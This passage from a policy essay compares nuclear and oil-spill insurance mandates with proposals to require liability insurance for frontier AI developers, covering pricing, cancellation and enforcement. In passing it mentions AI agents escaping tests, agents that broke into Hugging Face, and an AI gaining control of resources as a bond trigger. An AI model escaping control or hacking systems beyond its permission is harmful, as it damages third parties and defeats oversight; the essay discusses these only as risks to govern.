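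INPO normally keeps its findings private, but Trout cites an account by the political scientist Joseph Rees of at least one exception. After a power company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

| Body | Milder steps | Strongest step |
|---|---|---|
| ANI | Recommends repairs or adds a surcharge | Suspends or cancels liability cover |
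| NEIL | Helps members prevent losses | Could refuse an operator that leaves INPO |
| INPO | Inspects plants and warns managers | Takes its warnings to the board and the NRC |
| NRC | Inspects plants and seeks fines | Revokes the licence |

### Whether insurers made plants safer

Trout thinks insurers try hard to price each site accurately. He notes that ANI's Engineering Rating Factor correlates with NRC reports and with an INPO safety index that is normally private. This suggests ANI can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. But ANI says it communicates openly with both organisations, so its ratings may partly reflect what they have already found. The correlation also doesn't show that operators improved because ANI charged them more.

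The history favours the other explanations. Insurers had been inspecting nuclear sites for about two decades before the Three Mile Island accident. INPO was created afterwards, and Trout says commentators have found it very effective. The NRC can impose requirements on every plant, as it did after the September 2001 attacks and after Fukushima, and can revoke the licence of an operator that does not comply.

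Fear of paying for another plant's accident may also have helped, mainly by giving operators a reason to watch one another. Suppose an improvement at one reactor halves its yearly chance of a major accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and that such an accident would trigger the full $158 million payment for every reactor. On average, the improvement would save that reactor's operator only $7,900 a year in retrospective premiums, but it would save about $743,000 a year across the other 94 reactors. The industry as a whole could therefore gain from an improvement that costs the operator more than it saves them, and a body like INPO can press that operator to act. Other operators would also suffer if an accident turned the public or the government against nuclear power.

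Federal inspectors, insurers and INPO all oversee the same plants, and researchers have no uninsured American power plants to compare with insured ones. They could instead test whether plants that received an ANI surcharge fixed their problems faster than similar plants that narrowly avoided one. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that insurers played a supporting role and the NRC and INPO played stronger ones. The insurers' clearest contribution is probably NEIL's membership rule, which uses compulsory insurance to keep operators in INPO.

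### The cap as a subsidy

*Inadequate Accident Insurance*, by the Clamshell Alliance, which campaigns against nuclear power, calls the limit on required cover "clearly a subsidy" because the insurance would not pay for a serious accident. Operators don't pay to insure harm above the limit, so victims or taxpayers bear it. Operators also have less reason to prevent damage they will never have to pay for.

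A rough estimate of the subsidy for one reactor in one year is

*p × s × (H − C)*

where *p* is the chance of damage to the reactor's core, *s* is the share of such accidents that become catastrophes, *H* is the harm from a catastrophe and *C* is the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of core damage at 0.05 over ten years. If that applies to the whole fleet of 94 reactors, it means one such accident in about 18,800 reactor years. Assume that one in ten becomes a catastrophe causing $200 billion of harm. With a cap of $16.3 billion, the subsidy is about $1 million per reactor per year, close to the average premium for a single-reactor site.

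The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. With the insurers' 1981 figure of one serious accident in 400 reactor years, the subsidy would be about $46 million. Operators have made plants safer since then, and the one-in-ten share is only an assumption, so neither number is a firm estimate. But the case against the cap is much stronger if the insurers' old figure is right than if the NRC's is.

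The Act has cost the federal government almost nothing so far, as its defenders point out, because the government has not had to indemnify large reactors since 1982. That does not answer the objection, which concerns harm that nobody has insured.

Trout replies more convincingly that bankruptcy would limit a company's liability even without a cap, and that victims may collect more from a capped fund of $16 billion than from one bankrupt power company. The cap also lets insurers commit more money, because they know the most they could lose. This argument works well for a small operator, but a power company with $50 billion in assets could pay far more than the Act requires, so the cap does protect it. Trout, who has proposed a similar system for AI, suggests that raising a cap much above $200 billion, which is more than ten times the nuclear cap, would not make companies more careful.

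Sharing losses also weakens the operator's incentive to prevent accidents that cause damage below the cap. If a plant with two reactors caused $10 billion of damage, its insurance would pay $500 million and the operators of the 95 reactors would split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The plant's operator would pay $200 million for its two reactors. It would probably also lose the plant, which may be a stronger reason for care than the liability payment.

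### Conditions that helped the Act work

ANI insures a small number of large clients. In 2020 the United States had 94 operating reactors at 56 sites, few enough for engineers to get to know each plant. There are even fewer frontier AI companies. But nuclear operators, unlike frontier AI developers, must buy as much private cover as the market can offer, up to the NRC's required amount, so insurers can count on steady demand. Insurers raised the limit from $140 million to $160 million after Three Mile Island and from $200 million to $300 million in 2003, even though several companies had left ANI after the September 2001 attacks.

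Reactor technology also changes slowly. An inspector can return to the same reactor for decades and compare it with others of the same type. New reactor designs are harder for insurers to assess because they have no operating record. In WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a podcast from an insurance broker, the host says insurers' engineering reviews often determine whether such projects go ahead. An AI insurer would face this problem with every major model release, and a developer might replace a model before the insurer had learned much about its failures.

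A nuclear operator also risks losing its licence. When ANI suspends cover, it notifies the NRC, which already knows the plant and has the legal power to shut it down. An insurer suspending a frontier developer's cover would have no federal licensing agency to notify.

The government also took on risks that insurers would not. It provided most of the original $560 million and withdrew only as private money replaced its share. It still reinsures terrorism risk through a federal programme, which is why ANI does not exclude terrorism from its cover. If that programme ended, ANI would probably replace the separate limits for each site with one limit shared by the whole industry, as it did for a time after September 2001.

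## Oil-spill certificates and cancellation as a regulatory trigger

A nuclear insurer that suspends a plant's cover has to tell the NRC, which then decides what to do. American law on oil spills gives insurers a more direct power. A ship may not use the country's waters unless its owner can prove it could pay for a spill. Most owners rely on a guarantor, an insurer or other party that promises the Coast Guard it will pay. If the guarantor withdraws, the ship loses its right to use those waters. Until then, the guarantor generally has to pay victims even if the owner has broken its safety promises.

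Congress created the present system in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska the year before.

### Which ships need a certificate

Section 2716 of title 33 of the US Code requires any ship over 300 gross tons (a measure of volume) to have evidence of financial responsibility to use an American port, even if the only oil aboard is its own fuel. For tankers, the threshold is 100 gross tons. Ships of any size need the evidence if they transfer oil bound for the United States to or from another ship in the country's offshore economic zone. Government ships are exempt unless engaged in commerce.

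The Coast Guard checks the evidence and issues a Certificate of Financial Responsibility, valid for up to three years. The Act accepts insurance, a surety bond (a bonding company's promise to pay), a guarantee, a letter of credit or self-insurance, according to FindLaw. The US Coast Guard's *33 CFR Part 138*, which contains the detailed rules, provides standard procedures for three methods and lets owners propose others:

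- With an insurance guaranty, up to four insurers promise to pay. The Coast Guard reviews their finances every year.
- With a financial guaranty, up to four companies promise to pay, and at least one must be the ship operator's parent or affiliate.
- A self-insurer shows that its working capital and net worth each at least equal the required amount. Only assets in the United States count, but the operator must subtract its debts anywhere in the world, so few foreign owners are likely to qualify.

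Insurers that share a guaranty may split it by percentage, but none may cover only losses above a certain amount, so each has money at risk in even a small spill. Because at most four insurers can share a guaranty, each also has more reason to pay for an inspection than one of the 25 insurers in the earlier example of directors' cover.

A ship without a certificate may not use American waters. The Coast Guard can turn it away or detain it, customs withholds clearance, and the government can seize the ship.

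### The amount for one tanker

The required amount depends on the ship's size and hull. The US Coast Guard (2022) set the current rates to keep up with inflation. For a double-hulled tanker over 3,000 gross tons, the owner's liability for an oil spill is normally limited to $2,500 per gross ton, or $21.5 million if that is more. The certificate must also cover $300 per gross ton for spills of other hazardous substances, under a separate law. For a double-hulled tanker of 60,000 gross tons, the calculation is

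*(60,000 × $2,500) + (60,000 × $300) = $150 million + $18 million = $168 million*

If the tanker spills only oil, the guarantor owes at most $150 million. The rate for a single-hulled tanker is $4,000 per gross ton, which would raise the total to $258 million. The formula thus gives a lower amount for a safer hull, but it doesn't account for how well the owner trains the crew or maintains the ship.

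An owner of twenty such tankers needs to prove only that it can pay for the one with the highest liability, so two serious spills in the same year could exhaust a self-insurer's money.

### Claims against the guarantor

The guarantor must agree in writing that people harmed by a spill can claim directly from it, without suing the shipowner first. Lawyers call this direct action. The guarantor can then use only four kinds of defence:

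1. The owner or operator caused the spill by wilful misconduct.
2. The owner would itself have a defence under the law, for example because an act of war caused the spill.
3. The claims exceed the amount of the guaranty.
4. The claim does not arise under the federal pollution laws that the guaranty covers.

The defenses available to the guarantor do not include a broken safety promise, a false answer in the owner's application, or an unpaid premium, though each could defeat a claim under an ordinary policy. If an owner promises its guarantor that it will run monthly emergency drills, stops running them, and then has a spill that the crew handles badly, fishermen who lose their income can still collect from the guarantor.

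The table applies these rules to a $400 million oil spill from the 60,000-ton tanker. It assumes that the broken promise in the second row was neither gross negligence nor a breach of federal safety rules.

| What the owner did | Guarantor owes victims | Owner's total liability |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all its promises | $150 million | $150 million |
| Broke a promise to the guarantor | $150 million | $150 million |
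| Was grossly negligent | $150 million | $400 million |
| Caused the spill by wilful misconduct | Nothing, if the guarantor proves it | $400 million |

The guarantor's payment counts towards what the owner owes. The wilful-misconduct defence leaves a serious gap, because victims of the worst misconduct can lose access to the guarantor's money and have to depend on the owner's assets or a federal fund.

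The right to sue a guarantor directly is narrower for offshore oil facilities. Under the eCFR's *When is a guarantor subject to direct action for claims?*, private claimants can do so only if the operator is insolvent or bankrupt. This delays payment to victims who might otherwise collect immediately.

### Ending the guaranty

A guarantor that discovers the owner has broken a promise cannot refuse to pay spill victims, but it can try to recover its payment from the owner under their contract. It also takes over the victims' rights against the owner under other laws, according to the US Code's *Subrogation* section.

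Before a spill, it can give notice and leave:

1. The guarantor tells the Coast Guard and the ship's operator in writing that it will end the guaranty, and gives its reason if it knows one.
2. The guaranty ends 30 days after both have received the notice.
3. During those 30 days, the operator can correct the problem and persuade the guarantor to stay, or find other evidence that it can pay.
4. If it does neither, the ship may no longer use American waters, and the Coast Guard can revoke its certificate.

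The Coast Guard only has to check whether acceptable evidence of financial responsibility is still in place, not whether the owner broke a safety promise or whether the promise mattered. An owner can therefore lose its American trade within 30 days over a safety dispute that might take an arbitrator months to settle. A guarantor could abuse this power by threatening to withdraw over something trivial, though the owner would then have good reason to find another guarantor.

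The 30-day notice period also gives the guarantor a reason to look for problems early. If both recipients get the notice on 1 March and the ship spills oil on 20 March, the guarantor is liable for damage from that spill, even after the guaranty has ended. Suppose the ship has a 1 percent chance a year of a $150 million spill. The guarantor's expected claims are then about $123,000 for the notice period, compared with $1.5 million if it fails to notice the problem for a whole year.

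A guarantor's power to cancel is limited because the owner can replace a strict guarantor with a more lenient one, and a self-insurer has no guarantor who could cancel. It is also unclear how often guarantors have given notice because of poor safety rather than unpaid bills.

Under rules reproduced by FindLaw, passenger ship operators must prove they can pay for deaths and injuries, and their insurers must also give a federal regulator 30 days' notice before cover ends.

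### The truckers' version

Federal rules require many trucking companies to have insurance that makes a similar promise to the public, usually through a policy endorsement called MCS-90. If a court orders the company to pay for harm caused by negligent driving, the insurer must pay up to the required amount, even if the company broke the policy's conditions. The company must then reimburse the insurer for whatever the policy alone would not have covered.

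Suppose a trucking company lets an unapproved driver use its truck, which its insurance policy forbids, and the driver injures someone. The victim wins $750,000, the usual minimum cover for ordinary freight. The insurer pays the victim and asks the company to repay it. If the company has only $100,000, the insurer loses $650,000.

A truck-accident victim has to win in court against the trucker before the insurer must pay under MCS-90. After an oil spill, victims can claim directly from the guarantor, and they don't have to prove negligence because shipowners are strictly liable. Under both systems, an insurer that pays has to seek repayment from its client. Either the insurer or the trucker can cancel MCS-90 with 35 days' notice to the other, plus 30 days' notice to the federal truck-safety agency if the trucker is registered with it.

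### The shipowners' insurers refuse

Most large oceangoing ships get their liability cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by shipowners. The clubs had guaranteed payment for oil spills under earlier American rules but refused to do so under the 1990 Act. The US Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994), the interim rule that put the new system into effect, describes the dispute.

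The clubs already accepted direct action under an international convention of 1969, which let victims claim directly from them without facing the defences in the clubs' own policies. But that convention set lower limits on shipowners' liability, and victims could hardly ever break them. The 1990 Act made it easier for owners to lose their limits, and individual states could also impose unlimited liability. The clubs feared that American courts would extend unlimited liability to guarantors.

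The Coast Guard replied that the Act plainly capped what a guarantor could owe. It also thought the industry's objections to the rule stemmed from opposition to the Act itself. The Coast Guard had the better reading of the law, but an insurer that fears a ruinous judgment may decline to act as a guarantor even if its lawyers think the judgment unlikely.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* reported fears of a "train wreck" in which tankers could not get certificates and American oil imports suffered. The Coast Guard concluded that other guarantors would come forward and kept the deadline for tankers at 28 December 1994.

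Six days before the deadline, only two independent companies, First Line and Shoreline, were ready to provide the guaranties, according to The Royal Gazette's *Full steam ahead for Bermuda pair Shoreline and First Line*. A third scheme, OPAClub, had collapsed. Garfield (1994), in *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub*, reported that shipowners could not or would not set aside the money for the bank letters of credit it required. Tanker owners had to provide $20 per gross ton, with a minimum of $3.5 million, according to *OPA 90* (1994), a notice from the P&I club West of England. The owner of a single 60,000-ton tanker would therefore have needed a letter of credit for the $3.5 million minimum. OPAClub wanted this security because it planned to recover every payment from the owner responsible.

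### How the new guarantors managed the risk

First Line and Shoreline could promise up to $300 million per ship partly because the clubs still insured most shipowners. If First Line paid $100 million after a spill, the owner had to reimburse it immediately. The owner could then claim on its club insurance. West of England's board agreed to treat the guarantor's payment as if the owner had made it.

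The new guarantors mainly took on the risk that an owner could not recover from its club, for example because it had broken the club's rules, and could not pay from its own funds. They therefore had a strong reason to care whether owners met the clubs' conditions. Some schemes required the club to notify the guarantor if it cancelled an owner's cover, much as clubs notified banks that had lent money against a ship. The bank in *The Good Luck* lost money because it did not receive a prompt warning of this kind.

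Under these arrangements, an owner who broke a private insurer's rules could lose a public permit. An insurance club did not have to become a guarantor itself. If it found an owner's conduct unacceptable, it could cancel the cover and tell the guarantor, which could then give the Coast Guard 30 days' notice.

Prices reflected safety only crudely. Maritime Reporter (1994) gave First Line's rate for tankers carrying persistent oil, such as crude, as 50 cents per ton a year, plus 25 to 40 cents per ton for each voyage, depending on the ship's age. The owner of a 60,000-ton tanker making ten American voyages a year would have paid between $180,000 and $270,000. Using a newer ship could presumably save the owner up to $90,000, but the published rates included no discount for better crew training.

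The market grew quickly. By the end of 1996 Shoreline had 1,100 members and had issued 1,928 guaranties, according to The Royal Gazette. By then a company called SIGCo had taken over from First Line. UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution* (1998) says that the managers of three clubs helped set up SIGCo, partly to give shipowners some influence over their guarantor. By 1998 shipowners could also use two newer Bermuda firms, Arvak and Cofrsure. Shoreline's representatives later told the journalist James Brewer that the expected train wreck never happened.

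Insurers do not always offer the cover that a law requires. Alaska had required a direct-action clause in pollution policies since 1981, and after the *Exxon Valdez* spill it greatly increased the amount of cover that companies needed. A paper in the records of the Alaska Legislature describes small fuel distributors, barge lines and rural electric utilities that could buy enough insurance, but not with the clause. Underwriters were unsure whether the clause limited their liability to the face amount of the policy, and the same worry had deterred the P&I clubs. New firms did emerge to insure shipowners trading with the whole United States, probably because that market was far larger.

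### Whether certificates made ships safer

Tankers have spilled much less oil since 1990, in American waters and worldwide. But large spills were already becoming rarer before the Act, and several other things changed around the same time.

The Act phased out single-hulled tankers, and international rules later did the same. A second hull can keep the oil in after a grounding, whoever insures the ship. The Act also raised owners' liability. An owner loses its liability cap if the spill results from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. According to Standard Club, it also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or to give reasonable help with the clean-up. Exxon had meanwhile spent about $2 billion cleaning up after the *Exxon Valdez* and faced criminal charges, which was a warning to every other tanker owner.

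Certificates were already required when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, so it is hard to credit them with the later improvement. The Coast Guard wrote in 1994 that the basic mechanism had worked well in the United States for 23 years. The larger guaranties may have helped, but unlimited liability gave guarantors no extra reason to check on owners, because the guarantors' payments stayed capped.

Unlimited liability may also do little to deter an owner that holds each ship in a separate company, a common practice in shipping. If such a company's gross negligence in operating a 60,000-ton tanker causes $1 billion of damage, the guarantor pays $150 million, and the other $850 million may be uncollectable.

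The new requirements took effect in stages. Tankers had to comply in December 1994 and tank barges by July 1995, while many other ships could keep their old certificates until they expired. Researchers could in principle compare the groups, but large spills are too rare for a gap of a few months to reveal much. The certificates' effect on safety remains unproven, and the strongest case for them is that they give victims someone who can pay.

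### The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund

When the owner and its guarantor do not pay the full cost of a spill, victims can turn to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The fund pays for the federal response and compensates for certain kinds of damage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Most of its money has come from a tax on domestic crude oil and imported petroleum products. Its balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024.

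The tax was 9 cents a barrel, no matter how safely the oil travelled. Suppose two companies each import 100 million barrels a year, one in well-run tankers and the other in the cheapest ships it can find. Each pays $9 million in tax. The second company saves on shipping and leaves the fund to cover part of the cost of its extra spills, which is a form of moral hazard. Shipowners make most of the decisions about safety, but they do not pay the tax unless they also own the oil. Argus Media reported during an earlier lapse in the tax that refiners and importers usually pass it on to their customers, and that the fund covers cargo ships even though they are not taxed.

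The fund can recover its costs from the owner and the guarantor, which reduces moral hazard. The hazard is greatest for damage above the owner's liability limit and for owners that cannot pay. Oil importers, unlike nuclear operators, pay no more when someone else has an accident, so they have little reason to watch one another. Congress could instead charge shipowners and base each owner's rate on its inspection results and spill record.

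The flat tax expired on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS, so the fund now relies mainly on its savings and on what it can recover from those responsible for spills.

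## Proposals for compulsory insurance of frontier AI developers

Nuclear operators and tanker owners must prove they can pay for an accident before they operate. No American law requires the same of frontier AI developers, but researchers have proposed several insurance requirements. The proposals differ mainly in which harms the insurance must cover, how much it must pay and who may sell it.

### Liability for critical AI occurrences

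Insurance pays only what the developer owes, so Trout's 2024 proposal starts with special liability rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature could define these events by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

The developer would owe damages after such an event even if it had been careful, though it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Victims could claim only against the developer, not against a bank that had used the model, for example. The law would also cap the total damages.

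Counting near misses could greatly affect whether claims are paid. If an AI agent escaped from a test and did $20 million of damage to a third party's systems, a court might count the incident as a near miss because the agent could easily have done far worse. The compulsory policy would then pay, whereas today each of the developer's insurers could have a fair argument for refusing.

Besides the usual worry that developers could not pay damages, Trout makes two arguments for compulsory insurance. First, overconfident developers would discount a distant cost, but a premium makes them pay towards it this year. Second, compulsion brings in the safer developers. If insurance were voluntary, the riskiest developers would be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone.

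Trout expects insurers to model the causes of accidents, monitor developers, fund safety research, give safety advice and lobby for stricter regulation. Competition normally discourages such work, because clients can leave and rivals can copy the research. He argues that neither problem would arise if the law required developers to buy insurance and insurers pooled their money to provide it. His argument seems too confident, given that nuclear insurers, who work under similar conditions, probably played only a supporting role in making plants safer.

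### A shallow mandate and a deep one

In 2025 Trout compared two versions of an insurance requirement, and he favours the second.

| Feature | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | A wide variety, including small product accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
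| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread use of AI agents |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred if they insure only their parent |
| Insurer's finances | No minimum rating | For example, an A from the rating agency AM Best |

Insurers would have little trouble supplying the shallow version. Trout expects several large insurers to compete for the business, exclude catastrophes, and mostly wait for claims to learn about the other risks. Uncertainty would raise their prices, but competition for customers and claims data would lower them, perhaps too far. Even if the law stopped insurers from excluding catastrophes, catastrophic risk would be a small part of a mixed policy with a low limit. One industry insider told him that an insurer might then form a working group on that risk at best, and at worst would assign it to someone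 who was already busy.

A developer could satisfy the shallow mandate without an insurer reviewing its safety framework. Under the deep mandate, the insurer would have only a few clients to study and could lose $2 billion to a catastrophe the framework is meant to prevent.

Finding an insurer to sell such a policy would be difficult. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested annual premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, which would be $120 million to $200 million for a $2 billion policy. But those rates were for limits of a few hundred million dollars, and he thinks insurers probably wouldn't offer limits much above $500 million. These are informal impressions from unnamed people, and the rate might well be higher for a sum that no insurer wants to risk.

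### A mutual or a forced pool

Trout proposes offering developers a choice. They could form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to them. If they failed to agree, the government would make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, a pool that covers risks ordinary insurers refuse. He expects the pool to charge much more and do less to prevent losses than a mutual would, so the threat of it should push developers to form one.

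A mutual could ease insurers' shortage of AI expertise by borrowing engineers from its members, as nuclear bodies have done. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, 2026) describes a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites large American law firms as a precedent, since many of them insure one another through mutuals even though they compete fiercely and could buy commercial cover.

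Those law firms are more numerous than frontier developers, and their losses are smaller and more independent. If five developers formed a mutual with a $2 billion limit for each member, they could prepare for one full claim by contributing $400 million each. But if criminals exploited the same weakness in all five companies' models, the mutual would owe $10 billion, and each member's share would be $2 billion, the same amount it would have paid alone.

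Developers would also be judging their competitors. A member might go easy on a rival's weakened framework because it planned to weaken its own, or be harsh because it wanted to delay the rival's next model. Agreements among competitors about safety standards could also raise antitrust questions, and an exemption would meet opposition. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Republican senator Josh Hawley rejected the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Using independent inspectors and having outside directors decide on penalties would reduce the conflict of interest but not the antitrust problem.

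### Catastrophe bonds

The January 2026 essay from AI Frontiers proposes raising money from investors instead of insurers. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds and hold the proceeds as collateral in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster (the trigger) occurred, some or all of the collateral would go towards paying for it, and the investors would lose that money.

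A payout could be triggered by a court award, which is accurate but may take years, or by a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a stated amount of resources. The second trigger would pay quickly, but perhaps for an event that hurt nobody. Insurance could also pay once AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all developers. The essay suggests combining triggers, so that the money goes into escrow after a technical failure and is released if a court finds liability.

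The essay's formula for the coupon, as a share of the collateral, is

*coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)*

With an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10 to 14 percent. If five developers paid about $10 million each, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. According to the essay, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would meet Trout's $2 billion requirement for only two developers.

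Part of the coupon would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so a developer that weakened its framework could have to pay more. This incentive is stronger because the coupon is a multiple of the expected loss. On $100 million of collateral, a safeguard that halves the expected loss saves investors $1 million a year on average but cuts the coupon by $5 million to $7 million. The developer gets this reduction only if the index detects the safeguard, and nobody has yet built the index. These amounts are also small compared with the cost of delaying a model.

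Investors who dislike a new framework cannot cancel a bond before it matures. This protects victims, but it leaves the surcharge as the only penalty. If a regulator made bonds a condition of a licence, as the essay suggests, it could still refuse to renew the licence when the bond matured.

### Federal support above private cover

Two other proposals draw on the Price-Anderson Act. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop for AI losses that are too large and too correlated for private insurers, and introduce it in stages. It says its other recommendations depend on a national database of AI incidents, because insurers cannot price losses they have no data on. It also recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify companies' safety practices.

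CSIS is mainly concerned that a lack of insurance will slow the adoption of AI. A federal backstop designed to prevent that slowdown might do little to restrain developers, since cheap support would make risky models easier to insure. Staging the backstop would help if Congress released the money only after insurers had access to test results and incident reports. Congress could also make support conditional on the developer following its safety framework.

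*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, an article in Georgia State University's law review, proposes its own version of the nuclear scheme, with a pricing model and government oversight. Its main aims are to compensate victims and to let the technology progress. Its examples include risk-management tools in health care and self-driving vehicles. These uses are likely to produce many separate accidents from which an insurer can learn, so a pricing method that works for them might not work for a frontier model's first catastrophe.

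### Bills that stop short of insurance

No bill in Congress or a state legislature appears to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The closest is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

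Weil argues that Congress could add insurance to this bill by amendment. He objects that under the bill a developer would choose and pay its own auditor, just as companies selling securities before the 2008 financial crisis chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An insurer also depends on the developer for business, but it loses money if it overlooks a danger. Weil cites the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned.

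Other recent proposals concern liability, which would give insurers something to cover:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced by Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy in October 2026, would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards on agents that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack.
- A House Democrat released a draft the same month to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports.
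- A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and impose strict liability for catastrophes (Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*).

Under an Illinois bill, SB 3444, a developer that published detailed safety plans would instead not be liable for catastrophes unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. Catastrophes include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill requiring audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the sponsor filed the bill on 4 February 2026 and that it went to the Senate's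 assignments committee that day. Both bills faced a 15 May deadline for a Senate vote.

If Illinois shielded developers in this way and required them to buy insurance, the insurer would owe nothing after most catastrophes, so it would have no reason to study the safety plan. Weil and Arnold warn against such shields for the same reason.

### Cancelling a developer's cover

Suppose Congress adopted the deep mandate and let insurers make coverage conditional on developers following their safety frameworks. A developer might then have a $2 billion policy that costs $160 million a year and lets the insurer cancel if the developer materially weakens its framework.

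1. On 1 March the developer publishes a new framework that no longer requires hacking tests before release. A competitor is about to launch a better model, and the tests would take three weeks.
2. On 15 March the insurer objects. It offers to continue if the developer restores the tests or lets an outside evaluator run them.
3. The developer refuses. On 1 April the insurer gives it and a federal agency 30 days' notice, as an oil-spill guarantor would.
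4. On 1 May the cover ends, and the developer has not found another insurer.

Unless the agency now halts some of the developer's work, the only effect on the developer is a saving of $160 million a year. The agency could forbid new releases, which fits the promise the developer broke, but models already on sale would remain uninsured. Shutting those down as well could cut off hospitals and banks that depend on them. A ban on releases alone would also not cover models still being tested, including the kind of agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A sensible law might immediately halt new releases and dangerous tests while keeping existing services running under temporary insurance.

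Port officials can turn away a tanker that has no insurance certificate. CSIS gives an example from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports required the insurance, so the ships could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. There is no comparable place to stop an uninsured frontier AI developer. Congress could perhaps forbid cloud companies from serving one, but that would not stop a developer with its own data centres.

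The agency would get little help from existing law. California can fine a developer no more than $1 million for breaking its published framework. The federal government has stronger tools. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. CSIS reports that the Trump administration has used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The government can therefore stop a model in practice, but export controls govern who may receive a technology, and nothing obliges officials to use them when a developer's insurance ends.

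Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The bill would create a clearer power to stop models but would not solve this problem. The government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Only the Commerce Department could apply, and only to the federal district court in Washington, DC. A cancelled insurance policy would not by itself prove an imminent risk, because the insurer may have been unable to find out how dangerous the model was.

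The Hawley-Murphy bill would let attorneys general sue to block a developer, but only over a hacking offence, MeriTalk reports. Senate negotiators were also discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. In September President Trump suggested he would not sign new AI rules, saying existing powers were enough, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

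A mandate would therefore need its own rule barring uninsured developers from releasing or testing certain models. With that rule, the developer in the example would probably restore the tests, because three weeks of testing would hurt it less than an indefinite ban on releases. The insurer would decide when to trigger the ban, which the government would enforce.

That is a great deal of power for the single insurer that Trout's design would probably produce. A shipowner can look for another guarantor during the notice period, but a developer dropped by the only insurer could not get cover elsewhere, so it would need a quick appeal to someone who understood the tests. A joint underwriting association exists to cover clients whom nobody else will take, so it could hardly refuse a developer and might have to rely on surcharges instead.

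### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Many insurers doubt that they can price catastrophic AI risk. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable, because insurers do not know how large losses could be, how often they will occur or what their clients are doing. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, and can charge more when a model is hard to assess. A developer could then save money by being more open. Trout adds that a government agency would struggle with the same uncertainty.

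These replies show that insurers could price cover, but not that the price would reflect a developer's safety. A premium of $160 million for a $2 billion limit would be fair if the annual chance of a full loss were 8 percent. If the true chance were 1 percent, expected claims would be $20 million, and most of the other $140 million would be a charge for uncertainty. If a developer dropped one test, the risk might change by less than the insurer's margin of error. The insurer would then do better to require the test than to try to set a higher premium for developers that skip it.

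As a first step, Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the federal government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. An insurer could calculate what it would owe if, for instance, an AI-assisted attack shut down hospitals in ten states, and so learn how much money it would need and which policies were exposed. It would still have to estimate the chance of such an attack, which is harder.

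### Rich developers and captives

Trout expects the largest companies to meet a permissive mandate through captives, leaving smaller developers to look for scarce cover on their own. A well-funded captive would be enough to compensate victims, but it belongs to the company whose safety promises it is supposed to check, and it will probably share that company's optimism about the risk. It also has no outside customers to lose if its credit rating falls.

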